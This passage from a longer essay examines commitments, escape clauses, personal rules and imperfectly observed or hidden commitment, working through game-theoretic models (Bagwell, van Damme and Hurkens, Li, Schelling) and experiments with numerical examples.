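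An escape clause can also bring about the situation it was meant for. Suppose firms and unions expect the government to override its 2% inflation target in an ordinary year, so they agree on higher wages to protect themselves. Keeping inflation at 2% would now cause a lot of unemployment, so overriding the target might be worth 12 to the government instead of 3. That is more than the cost of 10, so the government overrides the target, as they expected. If they had expected it to keep to the target, it would have done so. A cost of 30 would have prevented the override, but it would also have prevented the government from acting in a banking crisis.

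Lohmann also recommends what German engineers call a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part of a machine designed to break first under stress so that the damage doesn't spread. A fuse in a household plug does this. She contrasts the gold standard, which countries could leave only at great economic cost, with the German central banking system, which went through major changes in 1957 and 1992 without disrupting the economy. The designers of such an institution expect it to give way at some point, but they choose where and try to make it easy to repair.

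Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) model a different case, a central bank that lapses at random, in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*. The bank makes the best plan it can but abandons it with a fixed probability, which they call "quasi commitment". A probability of zero means full commitment, and a probability of one means complete discretion. The bank resembles the guard who loses their nerve with one caller in 20, because it is no more likely to abandon its plan in a crisis than in a quiet year.

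### Exceptions that nobody else can check

People who make vows to themselves face a similar problem, because they are often the only ones who know whether an exception applies. The runner's friends can see whether the pavements are icy but not whether her knee hurts. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a saver who expects both to learn something new about her needs and to be tempted to overspend. She should remove all her later choices if she expects only temptation, and keep them all if she expects only to learn something new. When she expects both, she has to give up some flexibility and some protection from temptation.

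A version of their model with numbers shows how. Suppose someone has £100 to spend over two months. The first month may be ordinary or it may be expensive, perhaps because her children need winter coats, and the two are equally likely. When she plans ahead, she wants to maximise

θ log *c* + log *k*,

where *c* is what she spends in the first month and *k* is what she has left for the second. The number θ measures how much she needs the money in the first month, and it is 0.5 in an ordinary month and 1.5 in an expensive one. Her plan is to spend about £33 in the first month if it is ordinary and £60 if it is expensive. But when the month arrives, she will care less about the future than she does now, and will multiply log *k* by a number β that is less than 1.

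If β is 0.8, she is mildly tempted. Without restrictions, she would spend £38 in an ordinary month and £65 in an expensive one. She can do better by limiting herself in advance to two options, £33 or £60. In an ordinary month she will choose £33, because £60 would leave her too little for the second month, even given her impatience. She loses nothing by allowing the exception for expensive months, even though nobody else can check whether she needs the coats.

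If β is 0.3, she is so strongly tempted that she would take the £60 whether the month was ordinary or expensive, which makes the exception useless. Her best plan is to fix her spending at £50, which is too much in an ordinary month and too little in an expensive one. Amador and colleagues find that when the temptation is between these extremes, the best arrangement still has two options but must let her spend more in the first month than she would ideally like. The right amount of flexibility therefore depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much her needs vary.

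They find that when the saver could have any of a range of needs, the best arrangement can often be a minimum. She has to save at least a certain amount each month and can do what she likes with the rest. People with modest needs save more than the minimum anyway, so it doesn't affect them. Those with the greatest needs all save exactly the minimum, because any further exception would mostly let them overspend.

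Ambrus and Egorov corrected part of this analysis in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a cost that benefits nobody, and that this cost can fall on the people with the most urgent need for cash. A savings account that charges for early withdrawals works like this if the saver regards the charge as money thrown away. The charge hurts her in a real emergency, but it also discourages her from inventing one. Like the cost of overriding a central bank, it limits the exception to people who want it badly enough to bear it.

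All of this is necessary only because the saver's needs are private. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify those needs, the saver could sign a contract that released the extra money when she needed it, and temptation would no longer be a problem. The guard's manager could similarly make an exception for anyone who arrives with an ambulance crew, which is much easier to check than a story told through the door. But no contract can cover everything. Halac and Yared, who apply the same approach to government budgets, note that fiscal rules can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so it may be best to leave governments some discretion.

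### When one exception leads to another

Many people would object that the harm of an exception comes afterwards. Someone who has given up smoking may do little harm to his lungs by accepting one cigarette at a party, but he may find it harder to refuse the next one. On this view, the guard's calculation left out a harm because it treated each caller separately.

The psychologist George Ainslie has argued that people control their impulses by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. A smoker who accepts one cigarette can expect to accept others, so he is really choosing whether to be a smoker. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) turned this idea into a formal model in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. In their model, one lapse makes another more likely because people don't fully know how strong their willpower is and learn about it by watching what they do.

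Suppose the smoker has weak willpower but isn't sure of it. This evening, giving in is worth 5 more to him than holding out. If he gives in and remembers it tomorrow, he will conclude that he has no willpower and won't try to resist, which will leave him 9 worse off in today's terms. He therefore holds out tonight to protect his confidence. But if there is only a 50% chance that he will remember the lapse, the expected loss is 4.5, so he gives in. In the model, people who are confident in their willpower find it easier to control themselves because they have more confidence to lose.

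Bénabou and Tirole also find that being forced to behave well can backfire. If the smoker spends his youth in a boarding school where nobody can buy cigarettes, he learns nothing about his willpower. When he leaves, he may be less willing to test it than if he had sometimes resisted on his own. Ulysses has the same problem, since after sailing past the Sirens tied to a mast, he still doesn't know whether he could do it untied.

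Exceptions make it harder for people to learn from their own behaviour. If the smoker allows himself a cigarette when he is unusually stressed, he may later wonder whether he smoked because of the stress or because he is weak. He also has an incentive to remember the stress as worse than it was. A "bright line", such as no cigarettes at all, removes the ambiguity. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people are more likely to follow very rigid rules when they have little confidence in themselves and when excuses are hard to verify.

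One experiment comes close to testing the effect of precedents. Kirby and Guastello looked for pairs of payments over which each participant's preferences reversed. A participant might prefer a smaller amount today to a larger amount in six days, but prefer the larger amount if both payments were delayed by another 10 days. They then offered participants the choice between the smaller amount immediately and the larger one six days later, and told them truthfully that they would face the same choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Although participants could choose differently each time, 33% now switched to waiting for the larger amount. When the researchers also suggested that a participant's present choice was the best guide to their later ones, 46% switched, but the group was too small for the increase to be statistically significant. When participants had to make one choice for all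 five occasions, 84% switched.

That 33% switched suggests that some people resist temptation because they see their choice as part of a series. But two-thirds didn't switch, and a binding choice had a much larger effect. Part of that larger effect is unsurprising, since four of the five payments were in the future and these participants already preferred to wait when payments were in the future. The experiment also included no exceptions, so it can't show whether a person who skips one occasion for a good reason becomes less patient on the next. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested their explanation that people are protecting their opinion of themselves.

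This argument against exceptions applies only when there are later decisions. In the model, a weak-willed person always gives in during the last period, because no future choice depends on what he thinks of himself. If the guard will face only one caller and then retire, admitting that caller can't make it harder to refuse the next. Only the earlier calculation then applies, and the guard should open the door if the chance of an emergency is above one in three. A person may still care about having kept their word for its own sake and so dislike breaking a vow, but that doesn't give them a reason to leave out exceptions when making it.

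However, a single decision can contain several steps, and then one exception can still lead to another. Suppose someone reading a novel in bed intends to turn off the light at eleven. At eleven, another ten-minute chapter seems worth slightly less sleep, and at ten past eleven so does the next one. She loses only a little sleep with each chapter, but at two in the morning she is still reading. The LessWrong user ygert recommended a Schelling fence for this kind of situation. Eleven o'clock is arbitrary, but it is the last conspicuous stopping point. If she treats the choice as one between stopping at eleven and reading for half the night, she has a good reason to stop. She could have allowed herself an exception for finishing the current chapter, since that has a clear end, unlike an exception for "just a bit longer".

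### When rules are too strict

Refusing all exceptions also has a downside, and people often seem to suffer from it. Bénabou and Tirole discuss research by Camerer and colleagues, who found evidence that many New York taxi drivers stopped work each day when they had earned a target amount. Suppose a driver's target is $200 and he can earn $40 an hour on a good day and $20 on a bad one. He works five hours on the good day and ten on the bad one, so he works longer when he earns less per hour, and he makes $400 in 15 hours. If he had worked seven and a half hours each day, he would have earned $450 in the same time.

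One proposed explanation is that the target keeps drivers from going home early whenever they are tired. A driver would earn more if he made an exception for slow days, but on a tiring afternoon any day can seem slow. The target is easier to enforce because he can count his money. A later study by Farber disputed the evidence that drivers behave this way. If they do, the target might still be worth having for a driver who would go home after three hours without a rule.

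Some people even commit themselves in advance to indulgence. Kivetz and Simonson asked participants which prize they would want if they won a lottery. When the choice was between a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, and cash of equal or greater value, about 25% chose the luxury. When the choice was between credit towards grocery bills and cash, only 8% chose the credit. Those who picked the luxury explained that they would have felt obliged to spend the cash on things like rent. They could have used the cash to buy a massage, but they didn't trust themselves to. By choosing the massage in advance, they made an exception to their usual thrift and ensured that they would take it.

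Bénabou and Tirole take this as evidence that personal rules can be too strict. In their model, some people are so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they treat every decision as a test of willpower, including ones where self-restraint does them no good. Bénabou and Tirole mention misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. An exception decided in advance can help such people because using it doesn't count as a lapse.

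### Contracts with a penalty

People who don't trust their own willpower can also sign a contract that fines them if they fail. Bénabou and Tirole cite field evidence, including work by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, that some people want savings products that restrict their later choices. But people who want a commitment don't necessarily benefit from it, because the benefit depends on how much the contract changes what they do.

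Suppose someone wants to exercise regularly for three months, which would be worth £200 to her after allowing for the effort. She can sign a contract under which she loses £50 if she fails. Let *s*₀ be her chance of success without the contract and *s*₁ her chance with it. The contract's expected value to her is

200(*s*₁ − *s*₀) − 50(1 − *s*₁).

The first part is what she gains from being more likely to exercise, and the second is the fine she can expect to pay.

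| Who signs | Chance of success without the contract | Chance of success with it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone certain to exercise anyway | 100% | 100% | £0 |
| Someone certain to fail anyway | 0% | 0% | −£50 |
| Someone whom the contract helps a lot | 30% | 70% | £65 |
| Someone whom the contract helps a little | 30% | 40% | −£10 |
| Someone who needs the contract and always keeps it | 0% | 100% | £200 |

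A contract like this gives nothing to a person who is certain to comply without it, and a person who is certain to fail even with it gets only the fine. It helps other people only if it improves their chances of complying by enough to outweigh any fines they pay. The person who gains most would always have failed without the contract and never fails with it. Like Ulysses, she fits the player's claim on reading (a) but not on reading (b).

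It is also easy to sign the wrong contract. Someone who believes the contract will raise her chance of success from 30% to 70% expects to gain £65. If it raises her chance only to 40%, she loses £10 on average. A larger fine might motivate her more, but it will also cost her more when she fails.

An exception can reduce these losses when the failure isn't her fault. If she has a 10% chance of an injury that would make exercise impossible, cancelling the fine when she is injured saves her £5 on average without weakening her motivation when she is well. But if she can claim the exception just by saying her back hurts, she may notice back pain more often on rainy evenings, when she doesn't want to go out. Requiring a doctor's note would make the exception harder to misuse, and the trouble of getting one would discourage her from claiming it unless she needed it.

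## Will others believe a commitment they cannot fully observe?

A doctor's note lets the other party to a contract check whether an exception applies, but often people can't check whether someone has made a commitment at all. The supermarket's contract kept the rival out because the rival knew about it. If the rival had only heard a rumour of a contract, it would have had to decide how much to trust the rumour. The supermarket might also have wondered whether it could just spread the rumour without signing anything.

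Reading (d) of the LessWrong player's claim is about this kind of doubt. In the entry game, a commitment could still work despite some doubt, but the doubt didn't make it more effective. But game theorists have studied cases in which a leader's move influences a follower only because the follower thinks the leader might have done something else. These cases are probably the closest that formal theory comes to the player's claim.

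### A small error in observation

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked whether moving first is still an advantage when the follower sees the leader's move imperfectly. In his example, each player chooses between two moves, S and C. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, after the two models of competing firms. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
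|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from C than from S, whatever the follower does. The follower does best to match the leader's move. If they choose at the same time, the leader therefore plays C, the follower expects this and also plays C, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before she chooses, he does better to play S, because she matches it and he gets 5 instead of 4.

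Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong one time in ten. If she is certain that he plays S, she will treat any report of C as a mistake and play S regardless. But then he can earn 6 by playing C. She can work this out, so she can't be certain that he plays S. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, the leader plays C and the follower plays C whatever the report, so he gets 4, the same as if she had seen nothing.

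The same reasoning applies if the report is wrong one time in a million. Bagwell concluded that the leader's advantage disappears with "even a slight amount of noise". Huck and Müller (1998) give the general form of his result in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. If the follower always has a single best reply, the equilibria in which neither player randomizes are exactly the same as when both players move at once.

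The supermarket's contract is less exposed to this problem. Suppose the incumbent secretly decides whether to sign, and the rival gets a report that is occasionally wrong. If the rival were certain that the incumbent had signed, it would stay out whatever the report said, and the incumbent would earn 10 with or without the contract. If signing is free, the incumbent has no reason not to sign, so the commitment survives. But if a lawyer charges 0.1 to draw up the contract, the incumbent would rather save the money, and the rival can work this out too. Bagwell's leader is more tempted to back out because he has to carry out his commitment even when it succeeds, and playing S always earns him 1 less than playing C.

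### How a chance of deviation restores the advantage

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when errors are rare.

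If the report is wrong with probability *e*, the leader in this equilibrium plays S with probability 1 − *e* and C with probability *e*. The follower always plays S after a report of S. After a report of C, she plays S with probability

*q* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

When *e* is 0.1, the leader plays C one time in ten and *q* is 0.375. This is an equilibrium because neither player would gain by doing something else.

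The follower's best move depends on the probability μ she assigns to the leader having played S. She expects 2μ + 3(1 − μ) from playing S and μ + 4(1 − μ) from playing C. The difference is 2μ − 1, so she prefers S when μ is above one half. If the report is C, either the leader played S and the report is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or he played C and the report is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. These are equal, so μ is one half and she is willing to randomize. If the report is S, the corresponding probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, so she is almost 99% sure that he played S, and she plays S herself.

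The leader must also be willing to randomize. If he plays S, the follower plays S with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.9375, and he expects 3 + 2 × 0.9375 = 4.875. If he plays C, she plays S with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.4375, and he expects 4 + 2 × 0.4375 = 4.875. He is therefore indifferent and keeps most of his advantage. In general, he earns 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), which is about 4.99 when the report is wrong one time in a hundred.

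The chance of deviation can be neither too low nor too high. If the leader played C only 5% of the time, a report of C would be false about twice as often as true. The follower would ignore it, and the leader would then want to play C every time. If he played C 20% of the time, a report of C would be true more than twice as often as false, so the follower would always respond to it by playing C. The leader would then expect 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C, so he would stop playing C.

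The follower takes the report into account only because the leader might have played C. A railway company that was certain every passenger had a ticket would have no reason to employ inspectors, and passengers who knew this would have little reason to buy tickets. In this sense, a leader's advantage can depend on his deviating occasionally, and he also expects to do so, as the player's claim requires.

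But the leader gains nothing by deviating, since he gets 4.875 whether or not he plays C. If everyone knew he couldn't play C, he would get 5, so the chance of deviation only partly makes up for his inability to show what he has done. He also doesn't break a vow when he plays C, because nobody in Bagwell's game announces anything. The leader makes a move, and the follower may misread it.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used a computer to find all the game's equilibria when the report is right 99% of the time. There are three. Both players always play C in one, the leader usually plays S in another, and he rarely plays S in the third. In that last equilibrium, with *e* at 0.1, the leader plays S 10% of the time and earns 4.125, while the follower plays S after 62.5% of reports of S and never after a report of C. Turocy also found that the equilibrium in which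 the leader usually plays S requires the report to be right at least three-quarters of the time. At exactly three-quarters, the leader could still earn 4.5. If the report is less accurate, down to the point where it is usually wrong, only the equilibrium with a payoff of 4 remains.

Van Damme and Hurkens showed that a theory of how players choose among equilibria selects the one that favours the leader, which gives a reason to expect it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to games with several leaders and followers. They found that, for almost all payoffs, small observation errors approximately preserve at least one of the outcomes that backward induction allows under perfect observation. Neither result guarantees that a particular leader and follower will reach the equilibrium that favours the leader.

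### Others may expect a deviation that never comes

The follower would learn just as much from the report if other leaders, rather than this one, might play C. Suppose one leader in five always plays C out of stubbornness, and the follower can't tell which leaders are stubborn. If the ordinary leaders all play S, she receives a report of C from an ordinary leader with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and from a stubborn one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so she plays C after a report of C. An ordinary leader then expects 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C, so he always plays S.

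This works whenever the share of stubborn leaders is greater than the chance of a wrong report, although the equilibrium in which everyone plays C still exists. An ordinary leader in this example never deviates and never expects to. His advantage depends only on the follower's belief that he might be someone who does. So reading (d) can be true of him while the player's sentence, about what "I" expect, is false. In *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, Maggi (1999) analyses a model that, like this example, combines unreliable observation with a leader whose type the follower doesn't know.

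Accidental lapses can have a similar effect. Huck and Müller mention a model by Adolph in which players sometimes make a different move from the one they intended. Suppose everyone knows that the leader makes the wrong move one time in five, whichever move he intends. If he intends to play S, a report of C is still more likely to be true than false, so the follower acts on it. His expected payoff is 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 4.68. If he intended to play C, his lapses would make a report of S more likely to be true than false, and she would act on that too. He would then do better to intend S, so the equilibrium in which he always intends to play C disappears.

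A leader who never slips might get only 4, so being known to slip could add up to 0.68. This is the best case so far for reading (b), on which someone who makes a vow may break it despite intending to keep it. But it depends on the follower getting an unreliable report of the leader's move. If the follower could see the move perfectly, a leader who never slips would get 5 and one who sometimes slips would average 4.8. Even with the unreliable report, the leader who never slips could do better if both players settled on van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium.

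### When it costs something to look

Sometimes the follower can see the leader's move accurately, but only by going to some trouble. A rival chain, for example, might have to pay someone to search the public register for the incumbent's contract. Várdy (2004) studied this situation in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, and Morgan and Várdy (2004) studied it in the laboratory in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*.

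With Bagwell's payoffs, suppose that looking at the leader's move lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1. If she is certain that the leader plays S, she has no reason to look. He can then play C unnoticed, so she can't be certain that he plays S.

Randomizing can again help the leader. Suppose he plays C 10% of the time, while the follower looks half the time and plays S when she doesn't look. Without looking, she expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. If she looks, she can match his move and expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, minus the 0.1 she pays to look, so she is indifferent. The leader always gets 5 from playing S. From C he gets 6 if she doesn't look and 4 if she does, which also averages 5. He keeps his whole advantage in this equilibrium, but in others he gets only 4.

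This solution depends on the leader having only two moves. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, including the usual models of firms choosing quantities or prices, even a small observation cost leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. In the simplest of these models, a firm that can vary its output smoothly has a single best quantity for any given chance that the follower is looking, so it has no reason to randomize. The follower can work out that quantity without paying to see it, so she doesn't look, and the leader gains nothing from moving first.

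The result doesn't hold in every game or for every type of player. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) considers contests in which the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal of the first mover's action. In these contests, a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that the value returns if players are not fully rational, for example if they choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. A follower who knows that leaders make mistakes can learn something by observing the leader, much as she could when the leader might take an unintended action by accident.

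### How people respond to unreliable reports

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their game had the same structure and equilibrium probabilities as his, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three versions, in which the report was always right, wrong 1% of the time or wrong 10% of the time. Half the students in each version were leaders throughout, and everyone played five rounds, each against a different person. Another 22 people later played ten rounds of the version with 10% errors.

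The procedure made the errors easy to understand. In the versions with errors, each leader wrote his move on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn of 100 chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct move on the outside. The follower had to choose before opening the envelope.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders | Played S in the first round | Played S in the last round |
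|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10%, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

In the versions with errors, leaders increasingly played S, although they would have learned to play C if players had followed Bagwell's equilibrium. They had good reason to play S, because followers mostly trusted the reports. Followers received an unreliable report of S 212 times and responded with C only 16 times, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would have done so every time. Two leaders in the ten-round session played C in almost every round. They told the researchers that S seemed riskier because it could leave a leader with the lowest payoff.

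Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have settled on van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The final choices fit it reasonably well, since it predicts that 99% of leaders play S when errors are rare and 90% when they are common. But 20 leaders are too few to distinguish 99% from 100%, and the followers received very few reports of C. The same results would also be expected if followers believed what they read on the envelope. A leader facing such a follower does best to play S every time, which would earn him 4.8 on average with 10% errors and Bagwell's payoffs. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that leaders keep their advantage when reports are slightly unreliable, but little evidence that occasional deviations preserve it.

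The first round is the closest the experiment comes to a one-shot decision, and its results fit Bagwell's prediction much better. With 10% errors, only 10 of the 31 leaders in the two sessions started by playing S, compared with 15 of 20 when the report was always right. With 1% errors, the difference from perfect observation was small enough to be due to chance. Leaders seem to have needed a few rounds to learn that followers would trust the reports, and someone who decides only once doesn't get those rounds.

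### Learning from a partial record

If the leader acts many times before the follower has to choose, she can learn from his record. But she may be unable to tell some of his actions apart. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, is interested in security patrols, where a would-be attacker can watch for weeks and see some guards but not others. In one of his examples, the defender has four plans and the attacker has two. The defender's payoff comes first:

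| | Attacker plays A | Attacker plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Plan b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Plan c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Plan d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the attacker can observe nothing, the defender uses plan a, which is best for her whatever he does. He responds with B and she gets 2. If he can observe everything, she can build a record of using a and b equally often. He is then indifferent between A and B. If he chooses A, as theorists usually assume in a tie, she gets 6.5.

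Now suppose that a and b look the same from outside, and so do c and d. The defender can no longer build a record of using b, because she could use a instead and nobody would notice. The best she can do is use a and d half the time each. The attacker then divides his choices equally between A and B, and she averages 3.5. She earns more on days when she uses a, but if she stopped using d, he would see that the pattern had changed. Her commitment is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 4.5 when everything is visible, because he can hold her only to the behaviour he can see.

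The attacker, who is the follower here, may also have too few observations to estimate the leader's odds accurately. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, show that when the leader's ideal commitment involves randomizing, even slight uncertainty about the odds usually makes it a poor choice, except in zero-sum games. The ideal odds tend to leave the follower indifferent between two responses, so a small misjudgment can lead her to choose the one that is worse for the leader.

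Conitzer's defender would have this problem even with all four plans visible. Suppose the attacker watches for 25 days and responds to whichever of a and b he has seen more often. If she uses them equally, he plays B half the time and her average falls from 6.5 to 3.75. If she uses b 70% of the time, he plays A about 98% of the time and she averages about 6.2. Muthukumar and Sahai recommend this kind of adjustment, in which the leader moves slightly away from the ideal odds and can move back towards them as the follower gets more observations. They also find that a leader can gain only a limited amount by misleading the follower about the odds.

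Unlike these leaders, some would rather the follower not know what they are doing. A footballer taking a penalty, for example, doesn't want the goalkeeper to know where the ball is going. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The follower knows the odds with which the leader chooses but gets an unreliable view of the choice itself. Errors in that view never hurt the leader and may help, since the leader does at least as well as if the follower could see the choice perfectly, though no better than if she couldn't see it at all.

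### When the borrower might not repay

In Bagwell's game, the follower doesn't know what the leader has done. In other cases, she may know exactly what he has promised but not how strongly the promise binds him. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this second problem in one-time contracts. Its main example is a company that wants to borrow from an investor.

The company offers an interest rate *r*, and the investor decides how much to invest. An investment of *i* is worth 2*i* to the company and costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2. The company can repay *i* + *ri* as promised. If it defaults, a court seizes its assets, worth θ, and gives them to the investor. The company keeps *i* − *ri* if it repays and 2*i* − θ if it defaults, so it repays only if it owes no more than its assets are worth. A company with more assets has more commitment power because it would lose more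 by defaulting.

If the investor is sure of repayment, he does best to invest an amount equal to the interest rate, so *i* = *r*. The company then earns *r* − *r*², which is greatest at a rate of 50%. At that rate it would owe 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so it can credibly make this offer only if its assets are worth at least 0.75. If the investor can see the assets, a rich company with assets of 1 offers 50% and earns 0.25, while a poor company with assets of 0.1 can't credibly promise more than about 9.2% and earns about 0.083.

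Now suppose only the company knows what its assets are worth, and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance it is rich. The two types can no longer make different offers, because a poor company could offer 50%, pass for a rich one and default. In one equilibrium, both offer 50% and only the rich company repays. The investor allows for the risk of default and invests 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. The company owes 0.3, which is more than the poor company's assets but less than the rich one's.

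| | Rich company earns | Poor company earns |
|---|---|---|
| The investor knows which company is which | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Both offer 50% and only the rich company repays | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both offer 9.2% and both repay | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Both types of company earn more in the second row of the table, where some break their promises, than in the third, where none do. The investor's expected profit is also higher, at 0.04 instead of about 0.004. Li shows that when commitment power is hidden, a company can earn more than the weakest type would earn on its own only if some type defaults in equilibrium. If every company repays, the poorest borrows on terms it could have had on its own, and earns at most 0.083. Richer companies can't earn more than the poorest, because a poor company can always copy a rich one's offer and then repay or default, whichever pays better.

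This equilibrium strongly supports the player's claim, but whether it can last depends on how the investor would interpret an unexpected offer. Game theorists often restrict such interpretations with the Intuitive Criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this rule, if one type would lose by making the offer, whatever the investor concluded from it, and another type could gain, the investor should not attribute the offer to the type that would lose.

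Suppose a company offers 19% when everyone else is offering 50%. At best, the investor would infer that the company is rich and will repay, and he would invest 0.19. A poor company would then default and earn 2 × 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.28, which is less than the 0.30 it earns by offering 50%, so it has no reason to offer 19%. A rich company would repay and earn 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.154, which is more than the 0.10 it earns by offering 50%. The investor should therefore conclude that the company offering 19% is rich. Rich companies then prefer to offer 19%, so the equilibrium in which both types offer 50% breaks down.

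But the rich companies can't keep their new advantage. Once they all offer 19%, a poor company that stays at 50% reveals that it is poor. It can now earn at most 0.083 by being honest, but 0.28 by offering 19% and defaulting. So it copies them, and the investor can no longer trust an offer of 19%. Li proves that the only outcome that satisfies the Intuitive Criterion is the last row of the table, where both types offer about 9.2% and repay. The rich company gets no benefit from its extra commitment power because it can't show the investor that it has this power.

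Li extends the result to many types and other contracts, such as a government agency's promise to pay a supplier. He contrasts it with earlier work on repeated relationships, where hidden commitment power can matter. The difference may come from the repetition or from how those studies choose among equilibria, but his model is more relevant to a one-shot decision. It still requires investors to reason carefully about why a company might make a surprising offer. Real investors may not always do so, since the followers in Huck and Müller's experiment mostly believed what was written on an envelope. If investors distrusted any company that offered an unusual rate, the equilibrium with defaults could survive.

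Even then, the investor's doubt hurts the rich company, which earns 0.25 when he knows that it will repay and only 0.10 when he thinks it might not. The doubt helps the poor company, which can borrow because other companies are reliable. On reading (d), then, doubt about a commitment can benefit someone who intends to break it, but it hurts someone who intends to keep it.

Removing it requires outside evidence, and even partial evidence may help. Suppose a credit agency certifies that a company's assets are worth at least 0.3. The company can then credibly offer about 24% and earn about 0.18, more than twice what it earned before. But a company with assets of 1 gets the same terms as one that barely qualified, because the investor has to allow for the weakest company that could have received the certificate.

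## How can a decision made only once contain a "sometimes"?

The leader in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium plays C one time in ten, but he plays the game only once. The LessWrong gatekeeper also makes only one decision, either breaking the vow or keeping it. "Sometimes" therefore has to mean a probability, and what this implies about the vow depends on where the probability comes from.

Suppose a parent threatens to drive home instead of to the beach if the children keep quarrelling. The children might face a one in three chance of losing the beach for any of three reasons. The parent may have promised to roll a die and turn round on a one or a two. The parent may threaten to turn round for certain but give in two times out of three. Or the parent may have decided to turn round only if somebody gets hit, which happens in a third of the children's quarrels.

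The parent who rolls a five and drives on to the beach has kept their promise, because they made a randomized commitment, which they keep by following the roll, whatever it is. The parent who gives in has broken a threat, as in reading (b) of the player's claim. The parent who waits for someone to get hit has a policy that covers many possible quarrels, although only one will happen. Under that policy, driving on after mere shouting is a planned exception, as in reading (c).

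A die can therefore produce the same uncertainty as a weak will without anybody breaking their word, and it lets the parent choose the odds. But a parent who rolls a one will want to ignore it, since they were looking forward to the beach too. So a randomized commitment needs enforcement, just as a flat threat does.

### Threatening a chance of punishment

Suppose a skipper is about to make a single fishing trip near a border at sea. Crossing the border would earn him an extra 10, but he would lose 100 if the neighbouring country's coastguard seized his boat. If the chance of seizure is *p*, his expected gain from crossing is 10 − 100*p*, so any chance above 10% deters him.

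The neighbouring country would also lose 50 through diplomatic trouble if it seized the boat, and there is a 2% chance that the skipper will cross by accident in fog. The coastguard can't tell an accident from a deliberate crossing. If the country commits to seizing any boat that crosses, it expects to lose 0.02 × 50 = 1 through accidents. If it commits to an 11% chance of seizure, it expects to lose only 0.11, and the skipper still has no reason to cross on purpose.

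The difference can decide whether a threat is worth making. Suppose the country loses 0.5 in fish when a boat enters its waters. If it makes no threat, the skipper crosses and it loses that 0.5. If it threatens certain seizure, it loses 0.02 × 50.5, or about 1, which is worse than making no threat. If it threatens an 11% chance of seizure, it loses only 0.12.

Schelling called this a "fractional" threat. He observed that the lottery mainly makes a large punishment divisible, which is useful when the only punishment available is too big. If the coastguard could impose a fine of 11 that cost the country 5.5 to collect, the fine would deter the skipper just as well as an 11% chance of losing his boat, and the country's expected loss would be the same.

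He also warned that this calculation treats the chance of failure as independent of the size of the threat. Some people who ignore a small threat would obey a larger one. Suppose one skipper in 20 knows of an excellent fishing spot across the border and would gain 30 by fishing there. An 11% chance of seizure doesn't stop him, and the country's expected loss rises to about 0.41. A 31% chance would deter him too and reduce the loss to 0.32. A country that doesn't know which skipper it is facing should therefore set the chance of seizure somewhat above the minimum.

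A lottery can help even when there are no accidents. With payoffs that Schelling used, suppose a festival organizer is choosing between a large stage and a small one, and a band is deciding whether to play at the festival or elsewhere in town. The organizer's payoff comes first:

| | Band plays at the festival | Band plays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Large stage** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Small stage** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

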